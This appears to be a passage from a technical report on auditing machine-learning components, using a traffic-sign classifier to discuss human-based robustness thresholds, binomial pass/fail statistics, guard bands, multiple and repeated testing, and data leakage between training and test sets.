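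They first needed a scale for the size of a change, because the same filter setting can ruin one picture and improve another. Brightening a dark photograph makes objects easier to see, for instance, while brightening a pale one makes them harder to see. The researchers used Visual Information Fidelity (VIF), an existing measure that compares a changed picture with the original and agrees well with human opinions of image quality. It equals 1 when the quality is perfect and falls towards 0 as the picture gets worse. They defined the visual change as

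Δv = 1 − VIF

and set it to 0 if the change is invisible to people or improves the picture.

Hu and colleagues then defined two kinds of requirement:

- **Correctness-preservation:** up to a certain visual change, the component must be at least as accurate on changed pictures as on the originals.
- **Prediction-preservation:** up to a certain visual change, the component must keep giving the same answers as on the originals, whether right or wrong. It must do so at least as consistently as on pictures with hardly any change. This test needs no correct labels, so an auditor can run it on pictures that nobody has labelled.

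The limits came from an experiment in which about 2,000 people saw photographs for 200 milliseconds each and said whether there was a car in the picture. It covered eight changes: frost, brightness, contrast, defocus blur, random noise, JPEG compression and two kinds of colour shift. Each change had 1,000 pairs of original and altered pictures, and five people judged every picture. The pairs were sorted by how much the picture had visibly changed, and the limit was the point where human performance dropped by a statistically significant amount. For frost, the limit was 0.84 for correctness and 0.91 for consistency.

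None of the 13 image classifiers tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, although many came close. ResNet-50, a larger relative of the network in the German audit, had an accuracy of 99.6% on the original photographs and 99.1% with frost. By this standard, a sign classifier that reads clear pictures almost perfectly but has an accuracy of 79% in simulated rain would fail by a wide margin, provided that people could still read the signs in that rain.

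For Req. 7, this method would supply the severity but not the threshold. The human data determine how much frost or rain to include in the test, but the component only has to match its own accuracy on unchanged pictures, so a poor classifier can pass. In an illustration by Hu and colleagues, ResNet-50 recognises one car in three both before and after changes in brightness, and so satisfies correctness-preservation. An auditor would have to add a minimum accuracy from another source.

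The limits also depend on the kind of picture. For the small, blurry photographs in CIFAR-10, a different public dataset, the frost limit for correctness was 0.61 instead of 0.84. Traffic signs would need their own experiment, because choosing between 43 signs is harder than deciding whether there is a car, where a guess is right half the time. Rain was not among the eight changes, and VIF suits changes that resemble a loss of signal plus random noise, so someone would first have to check whether it works for streaks of rain.

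A more basic objection is that human limits need not match those of a camera. The participants saw a single picture on a screen for a fifth of a second, whereas a driver watches a sign approach for several seconds. A camera may have a different resolution, perform better or worse in the dark, or have a drop of water on its lens. Where people can no longer recognise anything, the requirements set no standard for the component. That may be acceptable for a display, because the driver would not have seen the sign either. It would be a serious gap in a self-driving car, which still has to respond sensibly in a downpour.

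The AMLAS guidance describes a more direct use of human performance. Developers of a system that looks for cancer in X-ray images could set the acceptable rates of correct and false alarms by considering how well human experts do the same task and how closely someone checks the system's output. This gives an actual threshold, but experts are not a fixed standard. The guidance cites a study by Krause and colleagues in which three retinal specialists labelled the same images, first by majority vote and then by settling their disagreements. The same model had 30% fewer errors with the second set of labels.

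### Minimum performance requirements

TÜV AUSTRIA calls the minimum values in its catalogue "minimum performance requirements". According to Schweighofer and colleagues, the first thresholds come from the business case and any legal obligations, and a risk analysis then refines them. Developers fix the significance level of the statistical test in advance and can make it stricter for the most critical requirements.

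Their example is a system that looks for scratches in the paint of metal parts, of which 80% are blue and 20% red. On a random sample, it could judge every blue part correctly and every red part wrongly and still be 80% accurate. On a sample with equal numbers of both colours, it would have to judge at least 60% of the red parts correctly to reach 80%. Whether red parts deserve that much weight depends on the business. A manufacturer might accept poor results on a colour it rarely sells, or it might have an important customer who buys only red.

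For the sign assistant, the method would probably produce several limits, whereas the German team had one. The business case might require the display to be wrong rarely enough that drivers don't switch it off, and the law might set its own minimum. The risk analysis would add limits on dangerous confusions, such as reading 60 km/h as 120.

The weakness is that commercial and safety needs can differ. Customers may be satisfied with an assistant that very rarely makes a dangerous mistake, because most of them will never experience one. The risk analysis is supposed to correct for this, but it needs an estimate of how often a wrong reading leads to harm, which is as uncertain here as in the lane-centring example. Schweighofer and colleagues also base the strictness of the statistical test on the remaining risk that the developers "are willing to bear". This is reasonable for scratched paint,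 where the manufacturer pays for mistakes, but in a car much of the risk falls on drivers, passengers and pedestrians, who have no say in the decision.

An auditor of Req. 7 would do best to combine the approaches. Experiments with drivers could determine how much rain to simulate, a risk analysis could identify the confusions that need their own limits, and the law could provide a lower bound on performance.

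### Fixing the threshold before the test

An auditor who already knows that the sign classifier scored 79% can easily find reasons for a threshold of 75%: the assistant cannot steer the car, heavy rain rarely lasts long, and the driver can usually see the sign anyway. These reasons are fair, but they would have supported a threshold of 70% just as well if the score had been 72%. The auditor would then learn nothing about the classifier from a pass, because it would have passed with almost any score.

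SMIRK's fourth detection limit shows how a threshold can shift. The written requirement allows the detector to miss a pedestrian more than once in five consecutive pictures in at most 1% of such sequences, but the results table uses a limit of 3%. The complete component's figure was 2.3%, which passes at 3% but fails at 1%. Borg and colleagues do not comment on the difference. It may be a slip, but a reader cannot tell whether the 3% limit was set before or after the result.

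The other parameters need the same protection. Three defensible metrics, three strengths of rain and three thresholds give 27 versions of Req. 7, and a supplier who can choose among them after the test needs to pass only one.

Developers can still use early results to improve the component. Borg and colleagues used development data to adjust how confident SMIRK's detector had to be before it reported a pedestrian, so that it would meet the limit of 0.1% false positives. When they tested it on new pictures, the rate was 0.21%. Because the limit had stayed the same, the failure was visible, and it showed why SMIRK needed the anomaly detector. Early trials can also show whether a threshold is attainable, although an attainable threshold is not necessarily safe.

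Sometimes a test shows that a parameter was wrong, for example because the rain filter makes signs unreadable even for people. In that case the auditor should keep the original fail on record, justify the new setting without relying on the classifier's score, and repeat the test with new pictures.

The German procedure already puts the choice of parameters first. Alagarswamy and colleagues do not report when they chose the 90% threshold, but they clearly did not lower it to let the classifier pass, since the classifier failed. In a commercial audit, where a pass is worth money, the auditor should date the list of parameters and leave it with someone outside the project before the first test.

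## Quantitative checks and the statistics of pass and fail

The sign classifier failed both tests that Alagarswamy and colleagues ran for Req. 7. The threshold was 90% accuracy, and the classifier reached about 79% on 2,580 pictures with simulated rain and about 21% under an adversarial attack.

The attack, projected gradient descent (PGD), calculates the direction to change each pixel to increase the network's error. It takes a small step in that direction, cuts back any change that exceeds the perturbation budget, and repeats.

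The attack budget of 0.3 seems large. Schweighofer and colleagues give 8/255, about 0.03, as an example of the small limits researchers often use for images, with human perception in mind. Alagarswamy and colleagues do not state the scale of their budget, but if pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the limit applies to each one, the attacker could shift every value by 30% of the range, which a person would easily notice.

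Passing the PGD test would also have been weaker evidence than passing the rain test, because another attack might find harmful changes that PGD missed. For the same reason, the 21% is an upper limit on the classifier's accuracy against the best attack within that budget.

### Observed accuracy and true accuracy

In both tests, the team compared the measured accuracy directly with 90%. The requirement is about the true accuracy, the share the classifier would get right among all pictures of that kind. The measured 79% is the share it got right in one set of pictures, and another set would have given a slightly different figure. The published verdict includes no margin of error and no probability that the test would pass a classifier whose true accuracy is below 90%.

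With a result as low as 79%, this hardly matters. But the same procedure would have passed a classifier with 2,323 correct answers and failed one with 2,322, although a difference of one picture is almost no evidence of which is better.

A statistical test deals with this by weighing two hypotheses about the true accuracy, *p*:

H₀: p ≤ 0.9 (the classifier is not good enough)

H₁: p > 0.9 (the classifier is good enough)

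The auditor assumes the null hypothesis, H₀, and rejects it only if the result would be very unlikely were H₀ true. Schweighofer and colleagues write the hypotheses with the symbol for observed accuracy, which must be a slip, because checking whether an observed 94% is more than 90% doesn't require a test.

For a measure like accuracy, they recommend the binomial test. It assumes that the true accuracy is exactly 90%, the best that H₀ allows, and that the pictures are independent of each other. The probability of getting at least *k* out of *n* pictures right is then

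P(X ≥ k) = Σ C(n, i) · 0.9ⁱ · 0.1ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = k to i = n

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose *i* pictures out of *n*. This probability is the p-value. If it is no higher than the significance level, usually 5%, the auditor rejects H₀ and the classifier passes.

Schweighofer and colleagues apply the test to a system with an observed accuracy of 94% and a required accuracy of 90%:

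| Pictures | Correct | p-value | Verdict at the 5% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 94 | 0.117 | Fail |
| 200 | 188 | 0.032 | Pass |

A system with a true accuracy of only 90% would get at least 94 out of 100 right in about one test in nine, so that result is not convincing. It would get at least 188 out of 200 right in only about one test in 31.

The null hypothesis determines whether an audit needs evidence that a component meets a requirement or evidence that it fails. *Get Global Guarantees* (2025), which is about robustness to small changes in the input, describes a test that starts from the opposite assumption, that the proportion is above the required value. If an auditor used this approach for Req. 7, a classifier with 16 correct answers out of 20 would pass, because a classifier with a true accuracy of 90% scores 16 or lower in about 13% of tests, which is too often to reject the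 assumption. A supplier could then pass by supplying very few pictures. An audit of a safety requirement should instead require evidence that the component meets it.

### False passes and false fails

The test can pass a classifier that is not good enough (a type I error) or fail one that is good enough (a type II error). The significance level limits only the risk of a false pass. The risk of a false fail depends on the number of pictures and on how far the classifier's accuracy is above the threshold. The table shows how often a classifier with a true accuracy of 94% would pass.

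| Pictures | Correct answers needed | Chance of passing |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96 | 28% |
| 200 | 188 | 58% |
| 420 | 389 | 90% |
| 2,580 | 2,348 | Over 99.9% |

In a test with 100 pictures, this classifier would fail almost three times out of four, even though it is clearly better than the requirement. Failing a small test therefore means only that the supplier has not provided enough evidence that the classifier meets the requirement.

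An auditor who can choose how many pictures to test can limit both false passes and false fails. Schweighofer and colleagues write that it is impossible to control both errors at once, because a stricter significance level produces more false fails, but this is true only when the number of pictures is fixed. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) recommends setting both error rates in advance, so that everyone knows when testing is complete, but warns that collecting enough labelled data is usually slow. Manufacturers face the same problem when they inspect a sample from a batch of goods. *Acceptance or Rejection of Lots* (2025) describes a method for calculating how many rejects to allow while controlling both risks.

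Suppliers can also estimate their chance of passing before they run the test. *Available Guardrails* (2026) uses a rule equivalent to the binomial test, under which a model passes if the highest error rate compatible with the results is within the limit. Developers can put an assumed true error rate into the formula to get the probability of a pass. According to the paper, a classifier that only just meets the requirement, with a true accuracy of 90.5%, would pass a test with 2,580 pictures only about one time in five and would need about 30,000 pictures for a 90% chance.

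### Applying the test to the rain result

The margin of error for the rain result follows from a standard approximation:

0.79 ± 1.96 · √(0.79 · 0.21 / 2,580) = 0.79 ± 0.016

The 95% confidence interval for the accuracy is about 77.4% to 80.6%, far below the required 90%, so sampling error is very unlikely to explain the fail. A classifier with a true accuracy of 90% would get about 2,322 pictures right on average, with a standard deviation of about 15, while this one got about 2,038.

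To pass at the 5% level, the component would have needed at least 2,348 correct answers, or 91.0%. With 2,347, the p-value would have been 0.052, just above the limit.

The same test is much more demanding for a single kind of sign. If the team used 60 pictures of each kind, 58 correct answers (96.7%) would not be enough to show an accuracy above 90%, because the p-value is 0.053. With 59 correct answers, the p-value drops to 0.014, which is a pass.

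*Get Global Guarantees* warns that approximations may be misleading when the sample is very small or the true proportion is close to 0 or 1. Here, the simplest one, which replaces the binomial distribution with a bell curve, gives a p-value of 0.043 for 58 out of 60 and would wrongly pass the classifier. Software can calculate the exact value instantly, so an auditor has no reason to use the approximation.

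The assumption of independent pictures is harder to satisfy. The German sign benchmark groups its training pictures into tracks, each with 30 pictures of one physical sign, according to *Efficient and Low-Footprint Object Classification using Spatial Contrast* (2023). If a classifier misreads a faded sign in one picture, it will probably misread other pictures of the same sign. The test set does not retain the order of the pictures, so an auditor cannot easily tell which ones belong together.

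In the worst case, all 30 pictures in a track would give the same result, and the 2,580 pictures would count as only 86 independent ones. The interval for the rain test would widen to about 70% to 88%. The classifier would still fail, but a pass would require 96.5% instead of 91.0%. The real effect is probably much smaller, because the team may have used pictures from many tracks. An auditor can avoid the problem by counting independent units instead of pictures. *Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* (2026) does this for object detection with laser sensors, where a unit can be a whole recorded sequence instead of a single frame.

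The interval accounts only for chance variation in which pictures the team used, not for the difference between the rain filter and real rain. Testing more filtered pictures cannot reduce that difference.

### Rare failures

A threshold of 90% allows one error in ten. More dangerous failures have to be much rarer, and showing that they are takes far more data. Suppose a component may miss no more than one stop sign in 10,000. If its true miss rate is *r*, the probability of seeing no misses in *n* independent trials is (1 − r)ⁿ. To rule out a miss rate of *r* or more with 95% confidence, that probability has to be 5% or less:

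(1 − r)ⁿ ≤ 0.05

n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − r) ≈ 3/r

Showing with 95% confidence that a component misses fewer than one stop sign in 10,000 requires 29,956 independent pictures of stop signs without a single miss. After *n* independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate is about 3/*n*, which statisticians call the rule of three. With 60 pictures of each sign, even a perfect score therefore only supports an accuracy of about 95% for each sign.

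*Uncertainty Evaluation to Support Safety of the Intended Functionality Analysis* stresses that this number of trials is a minimum and that any failure raises it. The figures below are for a limit of one in 10,000 and 95% confidence.

| Failures in the test | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 0 | About 30,000 |
| 1 | About 47,400 |
| 2 | About 63,000 |

Before the test, the auditor has to choose how many trials to run and how many misses to allow. A component that misses one sign in 20,000, half the permitted rate, has a 22% chance of getting through 30,000 trials without a miss, so a supplier may prefer a longer test that allows a few misses.

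*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases* (Kläs, Jöckel and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which a component may miss at most 0.2% of stop signs without giving a warning, and the test has to show this with 99.99% confidence. With 100,000 pictures of stop signs, a component exactly at the limit would miss about 200, but a component has to miss fewer than 149 to pass.

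They then allow for pictures from outside the component's intended conditions, such as signs in France when the car was meant for Germany. Nobody can test all such conditions, so they count every such picture as a failure. If these pictures make up 0.05% of the total, the limit for the rest drops from 0.2% to about 0.15%, and the permitted number of misses to a little over 100.

The calculation also assumes perfect labels. Even one wrong label in 1,000 would mean 100 mislabelled pictures, about as many as the permitted misses. For rare failures, an auditor would therefore have to check by hand every picture the component seems to have got wrong, as well as a sample of the others.

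Some limits are too strict for any test of this kind to verify. The lane-centring study by Shahbeigi and colleagues sets a limit of 10⁻⁸ per hour on the probability of leaving the safe part of the road. Showing this directly would take about 300 million hours of driving without a failure, or roughly 34,000 years for a single car. Engineers can set less strict limits for a component if other parts of the car catch some of its errors, but the car's safety then depends on how well those parts catch them.

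Sahu and Carlan (2024), in *Towards Defect-based Testing for Safety-critical ML Components*, consider it infeasible to test on datasets that cover every possible situation. They propose looking for pictures that are likely to reveal defects, and tried this with a stop-sign recogniser and the German sign benchmark. The recogniser's measured performance dropped on the improved test set, as they had intended. This is a good way to find weaknesses, but the score no longer estimates how often the component fails on the road, because difficult pictures are more common in the test than in traffic. The rule of three and the binomial test need a random sample, so an auditor should report results on randomly sampled pictures separately from results on pictures chosen to reveal defects.

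### Testing many requirements at once

An audit usually involves many tests. Req. 7 alone could require 43 tests if each kind of sign had its own limit, and limits on dangerous confusions would add more. Every test adds another chance of a false pass. If a classifier had a true accuracy of exactly 90% on each of the 43 kinds of sign, and the results were independent, the chance of at least one false pass at the 5% level would be 1 − 0.95⁴³, or 89%.

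The Bonferroni correction, which Schweighofer and colleagues describe, divides the significance level by the number of tests to keep the chance of even one false pass below 5%. For 43 tests, the level for each is about 0.12%. A classifier with a true accuracy of 90% has a 0.18% chance of getting all 60 pictures right, which is above that level, so even a perfect score would fail. The auditor would need at least 65 pictures of each sign.

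Whether the correction is necessary depends on what the auditor wants to conclude. Suppose a supplier is allowed to advertise accuracy above 90% for each kind of sign that passes its individual test. These are 43 separate claims, and customers may rely on any of them, so the correction makes sense.

A correction for multiple tests is unnecessary if the classifier is accepted only when it passes all 43 tests. An unacceptable classifier falls short on at least one kind of sign, say the stop sign. It could be accepted only if it passed the stop-sign test, which has at most a 5% chance of happening. Requiring it to pass the other 42 tests as well cannot raise that chance. TÜV AUSTRIA nevertheless requires a system to meet all of its minimum values at a "family-wise" significance level, which limits the chance of any false pass across the tests. This is stricter than necessary if a certificate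 requires the system to meet every value, though it would be appropriate if customers also relied on each value separately.

Requiring every test to pass makes good components fail more often. If a classifier has a true accuracy of 99% in the rain on every kind of sign and is tested on 60 pictures of each, it has an 88% chance of passing any one test at the 5% level. But if the results are independent, its chance of passing all 43 tests is only 0.4%.

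More pictures solve most of this problem. With 100 pictures of each sign, the classifier would be allowed up to four errors per sign, and its chance of passing everything would rise to 86%. An auditor who splits a requirement into many parts should therefore recalculate the number of pictures needed. Otherwise the audit will reject almost every classifier, and there will be pressure to drop the separate limits, including those for stop signs.

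### Repeated attempts

A supplier whose component fails will usually change it and try again. If each new version still has a true accuracy of 90%, and the auditor uses new pictures every time, each attempt has up to a 5% chance of passing. Over ten attempts, the chance of at least one pass is up to about 40%.

The auditor can limit this by making the significance levels add up to no more than 5%, for example by using 2.5% for the first attempt, 1.25% for the second, and half the previous level for each later attempt. In a large test, this makes it only slightly harder for an honest supplier to pass. With 2,580 pictures, lowering the level from 5% to 2.5% raises the required number of correct answers from 2,348 to about 2,352.

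An auditor who keeps adding pictures until the result is good enough also raises the chance of a false pass, because each look at the results is another opportunity for one. For example, after 94 correct answers out of 100, the auditor might test another 100 and hope for 188 out of 200. The auditor should decide beforehand how many pictures to use and when to look at the results.

Reusing the same pictures creates a different problem. Developers who learn which signs the classifier misread can collect similar examples and train it on them. The score on the reused pictures then rises, but the score on others may not, and no adjustment of the significance level reliably corrects for this.

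Nessler, Hochreiter and Doms (2023) argue in *Functional trustworthiness of AI systems by statistically valid testing* that no information about the test pictures may reach the training process, not even through what the engineers remember. They call fixed test sets for certification a fallacy, because nobody could rule out that information from them would reach training. Researchers can use fixed public benchmarks to compare methods, but a certificate concerns one model and its performance in the real world. Nessler and colleagues therefore want auditors to draw a new random sample after training ends.

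The German sign benchmark is public, so any supplier could study its test pictures before an audit. This does no harm in a demonstration, and the classifier failed anyway. In a commercial audit, it would be safest to use new pictures for every attempt, but they are expensive. A cheaper option is to keep the pictures secret and tell the supplier only whether the component passed. Each result still reveals a little about the pictures, so the auditor should also limit the number of attempts and publish that number with the verdict.

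### Guard bands and who bears the risk

People who test scales, radar guns and steel parts have long had to decide how to treat measurements close to a limit. The main reference is the guide JCGM 106, which the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML) has reproduced as *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012). It distinguishes the limit that the true value must meet from the limit that the measured value must meet. The gap between them is called a guard band.

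The guide describes three decision rules:

- **Simple acceptance** uses no guard band. An item passes if the measured value is within the limit. If the value is right at the limit, the chance of a wrong decision is about 50% either way.
- **Guarded acceptance** requires the measured value to be better than the limit by some margin. This makes false passes rarer and false fails more common.
- **Guarded rejection** fails an item only if the measured value is worse than the limit by some margin. OIML gives the example of a speed limit of 100 km/h and a radar with an uncertainty of 2%. To be at least 99.9% sure that a driver was speeding, the police should issue a ticket only from about 107 km/h.

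The margin, or guard band, is usually a multiple of the expanded uncertainty, *U*, which is twice the standard uncertainty of the measurement. *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019), from ILAC, the global association for laboratory accreditation, lists several options, including a guard band of *U*, which keeps the risk of a false pass below 2.5%, and one of 0.83 *U*, the default in a 2017 standard for machined parts, which keeps it below 5%.

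These rules also suit the sign classifier, although its uncertainty comes from the choice of pictures rather than an instrument. *Statistical methods guidelines for the evaluation of conformity with specified requirements*, published by the British Standards Institution, explicitly includes uncertainty due to sampling. For 2,580 pictures and an accuracy of 90%, the standard uncertainty is 0.59 percentage points, so *U* is about 1.2 points. The table shows what each rule would mean.

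| Decision rule | Correct answers needed | Chance that a classifier with 90% true accuracy passes | Chance that a classifier with 91% true accuracy fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guarded rejection, *U* | 2,292 (88.8%) | 98% | Under 0.1% |
| Simple acceptance | 2,323 (90.0%) | 49% | 4% |
| Guarded acceptance, 0.83 *U* | 2,348 (91.0%) | 5% | 49% |
| Guarded acceptance, *U* | 2,353 (91.2%) | 2% | 62% |

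The German team used simple acceptance. The binomial test at the 5% level is a form of guarded acceptance and requires the same 2,348 correct answers as a guard band of 0.83 *U*. The rain result fails under every rule.

OIML calls the probability of a false pass the consumer's risk and the probability of a false fail the producer's risk, after the party that usually suffers from the mistake. Simple acceptance is also called "shared risk". Guarded acceptance moves risk from the consumer to the producer, and guarded rejection does the opposite.

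The rules also give suppliers different incentives. Under guarded acceptance, more pictures mean a narrower guard band, so the supplier of a good classifier benefits from a larger test. Under guarded rejection, a small test widens the margin in the supplier's favour. With 100 pictures, *U* is six percentage points, so a classifier with an observed accuracy of 84% would still pass. Simple acceptance has a similar weakness, since a poor classifier is more likely to pass a small test by chance. OIML notes that simple acceptance therefore usually comes with a limit on the measurement uncertainty, which for the sign classifier would be a minimum number of pictures.

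According to ILAC, the recipient of the verdict specifies the decision rule and takes the risk of a wrong decision. This is reasonable when a factory has its own gauges checked. With a car component, the recipient may be the supplier or the carmaker, but a false pass mainly endangers people on the road. A regulator or an independent auditor should therefore set the rule, and should choose guarded acceptance when a failure would be dangerous. For a display that the driver can ignore, simple acceptance with a large test may be enough.

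The overall risk of a wrong pass depends on what producers submit as well as on the significance level, as OIML explains, so a 5% level does not mean that only 5% of the classifiers that pass are bad. Suppose 95 of 100 submitted classifiers have a true accuracy of 90% and the other five have 93%. With 2,580 pictures, about four of the 95 would pass, along with all five better ones, so nearly half of the passes would be wrong. If most producers submit classifiers well above the limit, wrong passes are rare under any of the rules.

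ILAC also allows verdicts other than pass and fail. With a guard band of *U* on both sides of the limit, a result between 90% and 91.2% would be a "conditional pass" and one between 88.8% and 90% a "conditional fail". These verdicts are more informative, but a carmaker could easily treat a conditional pass as a pass. The British guidelines give no rule for handling an inconclusive result. For Req. 7, an auditor could record that the supplier has not yet shown compliance and allow one more test, with new pictures and a significance level chosen before the first test.

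## Evidence-based checks of documents, code and data

The calculations for Req. 7 all assume that the test pictures are new to the classifier. If it was trained on them or on near-copies, a high score may only mean that it has memorised the answers. Req. 30 guards against this by requiring independent datasets.

### The audit of Req. 30

Alagarswamy and colleagues saw no parameters to set for Req. 30, so they began by examining the datasets' documentation, the code that produced the datasets, and the images. They found that the developers had split the data into three disjoint sets before training. They concluded that the sets were independent and followed the same distribution, and gave the requirement a pass.

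The slides that von Twickel presented in June 2023 are more cautious, stating that the source code shows three disjoint datasets but only that these "appear independent". The caution is justified, because independence is the stronger property. Sets are disjoint if they have no picture in common, and independent if knowing the pictures in one does not help to predict those in the other, beyond what follows from knowing what German traffic signs generally look like. Two photographs of the same stop sign, taken a fraction of a second apart, can be in disjoint sets, but a network that has memorised one will probably classify the other correctly.

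The German sign benchmark consists entirely of such series, called tracks, each with 30 pictures of one physical sign. Stallkamp, Schlipsing and colleagues (2012) made it from about ten hours of daytime video, as they describe in *Man vs. Computer*. They discarded tracks with fewer than 30 pictures and took 30 evenly spaced pictures from each of the others. According to the benchmark's official web page, Institut für Neuroinformatik's *Dataset*, each physical sign appears in only one track, so the 51,840 pictures show about 1,730 signs. The camera took 25 pictures a second, so the shortest tracks cover little more than a second of driving.

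A random split of the pictures would scatter these tracks across the sets. If developers set aside a random fifth of the pictures, then for a typical picture in that fifth, there is a 96% chance that the training set contains the picture directly before or after it. The training set is practically certain to contain another picture of the same sign.

Stallkamp and colleagues avoided this by assigning all pictures of a sign to the same set, since the sets would otherwise not be statistically independent. For the same reason, they had doubts about a 2010 study of Spanish signs, which reported 95.5% accuracy on about 36,000 pictures but used a random split that only preserved the proportions of the different kinds of sign.

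Alagarswamy and colleagues warn that pictures from a video of a single scene should not be split across different sets. However, they do not report how the code divided the data or whether it kept the pictures of each sign together.

The rain test averages 60 pictures for each kind of sign, which suggests that at least the test pictures were sound. The rarest kinds in the benchmark can have as few as nine physical signs, and about a quarter of all signs went into the official test set, so these kinds should have about two signs there, or 60 pictures. The team may well have drawn its test pictures from the official test set, which shares no signs with the official training set. In that case, the doubt concerns only the third dataset, which developers use to compare versions of the network. A leak there would make them overestimate their progress, but they could still discover the mistake in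 the final test.

Req. 30 covers all three datasets, though. The published evidence supports the finding that they were disjoint but does not establish whether they were independent. An auditor with only this evidence should not have passed the requirement until the developers explained what they had done with the tracks.

### The parameter that Req. 30 leaves out

Req. 30 has a parameter, the unit that must not appear in more than one set. For traffic signs, it could be the picture, the physical sign, the stretch of road or the whole drive. Separating by sign is much better than separating by picture, but pictures of two signs on the same street still share weather, light and camera.

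Researchers have used different units to split different kinds of data into training and test sets. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a collection of railway-signal videos that averages 469 pictures per sequence, even at one picture per second, and recommends keeping each sequence in a single set. *Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (2025) reviews a study of nuScenes and Argoverse 2, two public collections of driving data used for map-making networks. The recording cars had often returned to the same places, so the same streets appeared in both the training and test sets. When the researchers separated the sets by location, performance dropped significantly, and some earlier conclusions about which network designs worked best became doubtful.

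The strictest option is to test on a different dataset from the ones used for training. For some of its tests, *Traffic Sign Recognition in Autonomous Driving* (2026) excludes all images in the target dataset from training, including that dataset's own training split.

How training and test data are separated should depend on what will be new to the component in use. A sign assistant will mostly be used on signs, roads and days that are not in its training data, so separation by sign is the minimum and separation by drive would be better. However, larger units leave fewer independent units to test on, and ten hours of video might contain too few separate drives for a useful test.

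### Forms of data leakage

Scattered tracks are one form of data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the model during development and inflates the test result. Schweighofer and colleagues divide leaks into those that arise during data collection and those that arise during data preparation. The table applies their main categories to traffic signs.

| Form | Example | Where an auditor can find it |
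|---|---|---|
| Duplicates | One photograph is in both sets under two file names | The pictures |
| Group leakage | Pictures of one stop sign are in both sets | Sequence numbers and the code for the split |
| Target leakage | The network also receives the car's speed just after the sign, which hints at the limit | The list of inputs |
| Preparation before the split | Developers adjust the brightness of all pictures using an average that includes the test pictures | The order of steps in the code |
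| Temporal leakage | The training data are more recent than the test data | Recording dates |
| Developers' knowledge | Engineers study the test pictures and adapt the network to them | Access records and interviews |

Sometimes the leak comes from collecting each class differently. Schweighofer and colleagues give the example of a network that identifies birds by their calls. If each species' recordings come from a source with its own audio format, the network can learn to recognise the format instead of the bird. It will then score well on test recordings from the same sources but fail on new recordings that all have one format.

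An auditor needs both the code and the data to find these leaks. DataEval's *Data Leakage*, part of the documentation for a tool that checks datasets, describes duplicates as a fault in the data, while several other leaks come from the way developers arrange the processing steps. For example, developers may use a method that compresses each picture into a few numbers. If they fit it to all the data before splitting off the test set, the compressed training data contain information from the test set. This leak raises accuracy, and people tend to attribute the gain to the compression.

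Some leaks do more harm than others. An average brightness from tens of thousands of pictures hardly changes when the test pictures are left out, so that mistake would probably not affect the sign classifier's score. Group leakage can be much worse. Schweighofer and colleagues cite the first version of a 2017 study by Rajpurkar, in which a network was trained to detect pneumonia in chest X-rays. The dataset had 112,120 images of 30,805 patients, an average of 3.6 each. The researchers randomly assigned 80% of the images to training and 20% to validation, so many patients were in both sets, and the network could use patient features it had memorised. Later versions took the patients into account when splitting the data, and performance was poorer. The sign benchmark has 30 pictures per sign, so a random split would put the same sign in both sets even more often.

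Adimoolam (2026) measured how duplicates affected the test scores of a network that outlines objects in pictures. On a standard precision score, the network reached 79.7 on test pictures that were also in its training data and 65.4 on the others. The score on the full test set was 79.4, so nearly all of the test pictures must have been in the training data. Anyone who read only the published score would have overestimated the network's precision on new pictures by about 14 points.

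TÜV AUSTRIA's auditors have found similar mistakes in practice. Schweighofer and colleagues list developers who put pictures from one video on both sides of the split, normalised the data or selected features before splitting it, or collected different parts of their data from different internet sources. They do not report how often each mistake occurred. Like Nessler and colleagues, they also want to withhold the test data from the development team, although Req. 30 as worded does not require this.

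### The steps of a criterion audit

The German project describes the evidence-based check in a few sentences. In *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems*, Lam, Davidovic and colleagues (2024) set out a fuller procedure called a criterion audit, which they model on financial audits. They work for the audit firm BABL AI and have used the procedure to check hiring software under a New York City law.

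In a criterion audit, an independent auditor compares a system with a public list of criteria based on a law or standard. Each criterion has to be precise enough for the auditor to reach an unambiguous opinion from evidence that is available. Req. 30 does not meet this condition, because one auditor could apply "independent" to pictures and another to signs. For the New York law, Lam and colleagues broke each criterion into smaller ones, some of which require the company to justify its choices. Req. 30 could be divided in the same way:

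- The developers have named the unit of separation and justified it.
- All pictures from one unit are in the same set.
- No test picture has a near-copy in the training data.
- The developers fitted every preparation step to the training data alone.
- They have recorded who had access to the test data and when.

The audit would then proceed as follows.

1. Scoping. The auditor learns how the system works and which processes matter, through a questionnaire or interviews. For Req. 30, this means finding out where the pictures came from, how many recordings there were, and whether the developers used a network that someone else had already trained on other pictures.
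2. Submission of evidence. The developers hand over the description of the datasets, the code for the split, the list of files in each set and the training log. The auditor can ask for more.
3. Preliminary opinion. The auditor decides whether the evidence, if true, satisfies each criterion. Code that shuffles individual pictures would already fail the second one.
4. Verification. The auditor checks whether the evidence is true, for example by watching the developers repeat a calculation. They could run the split again with the same settings and compare the resulting lists with those in the training log. The auditor then forms a final opinion.
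5. Publication. The report gives the result for each criterion, the overall outcome and the auditor's formal opinion, along with the scope and a summary of the work. The system then receives a certificate that states the outcome.

Verification matters for Req. 30 because code only shows what happens when someone runs it. A developer could write code that splits the data correctly, train the network on an older version of the data, and submit the code in good faith. To rule this out, the auditor has to link the file lists to the network under audit. Digital fingerprints of the files, stored when training began, would provide that link. Alagarswamy and colleagues do not describe such a step, but they needed one less because the project team had trained the network itself.

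Procedures like this may become more common in Germany. According to usd, BSI's draft framework A5 is based on ISAE 3000, an international standard for assurance audits. Lam and colleagues cite the same standard for the qualities of good criteria, including completeness, neutrality and understandability.

### How much access the auditor needs

Lam and colleagues distinguish two approaches. In direct assessment, the auditor tests the system, either with full access to the model or through an intermediary. In indirect verification, the company tests the system and the auditor examines the evidence it submits. They consider direct assessment a better safeguard against rubber-stamping and indirect verification more efficient for companies with their own audit teams. They chose indirect verification for their procedure because, they argue, auditors who run tests themselves may be unable to judge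 those tests impartially.

That argument is weak for Req. 30. Comparing two lists of files takes little skill and leaves little room for bias, while an auditor who only reads the company's account of the comparison could miss an error. How much an auditor can find depends on what the company provides:

| Access | What the auditor can establish | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | The developers planned to separate the data by sign | Whether they did so |
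| Code as well | The split and the preparation steps are in the right order | Whether this code produced the data for this network |
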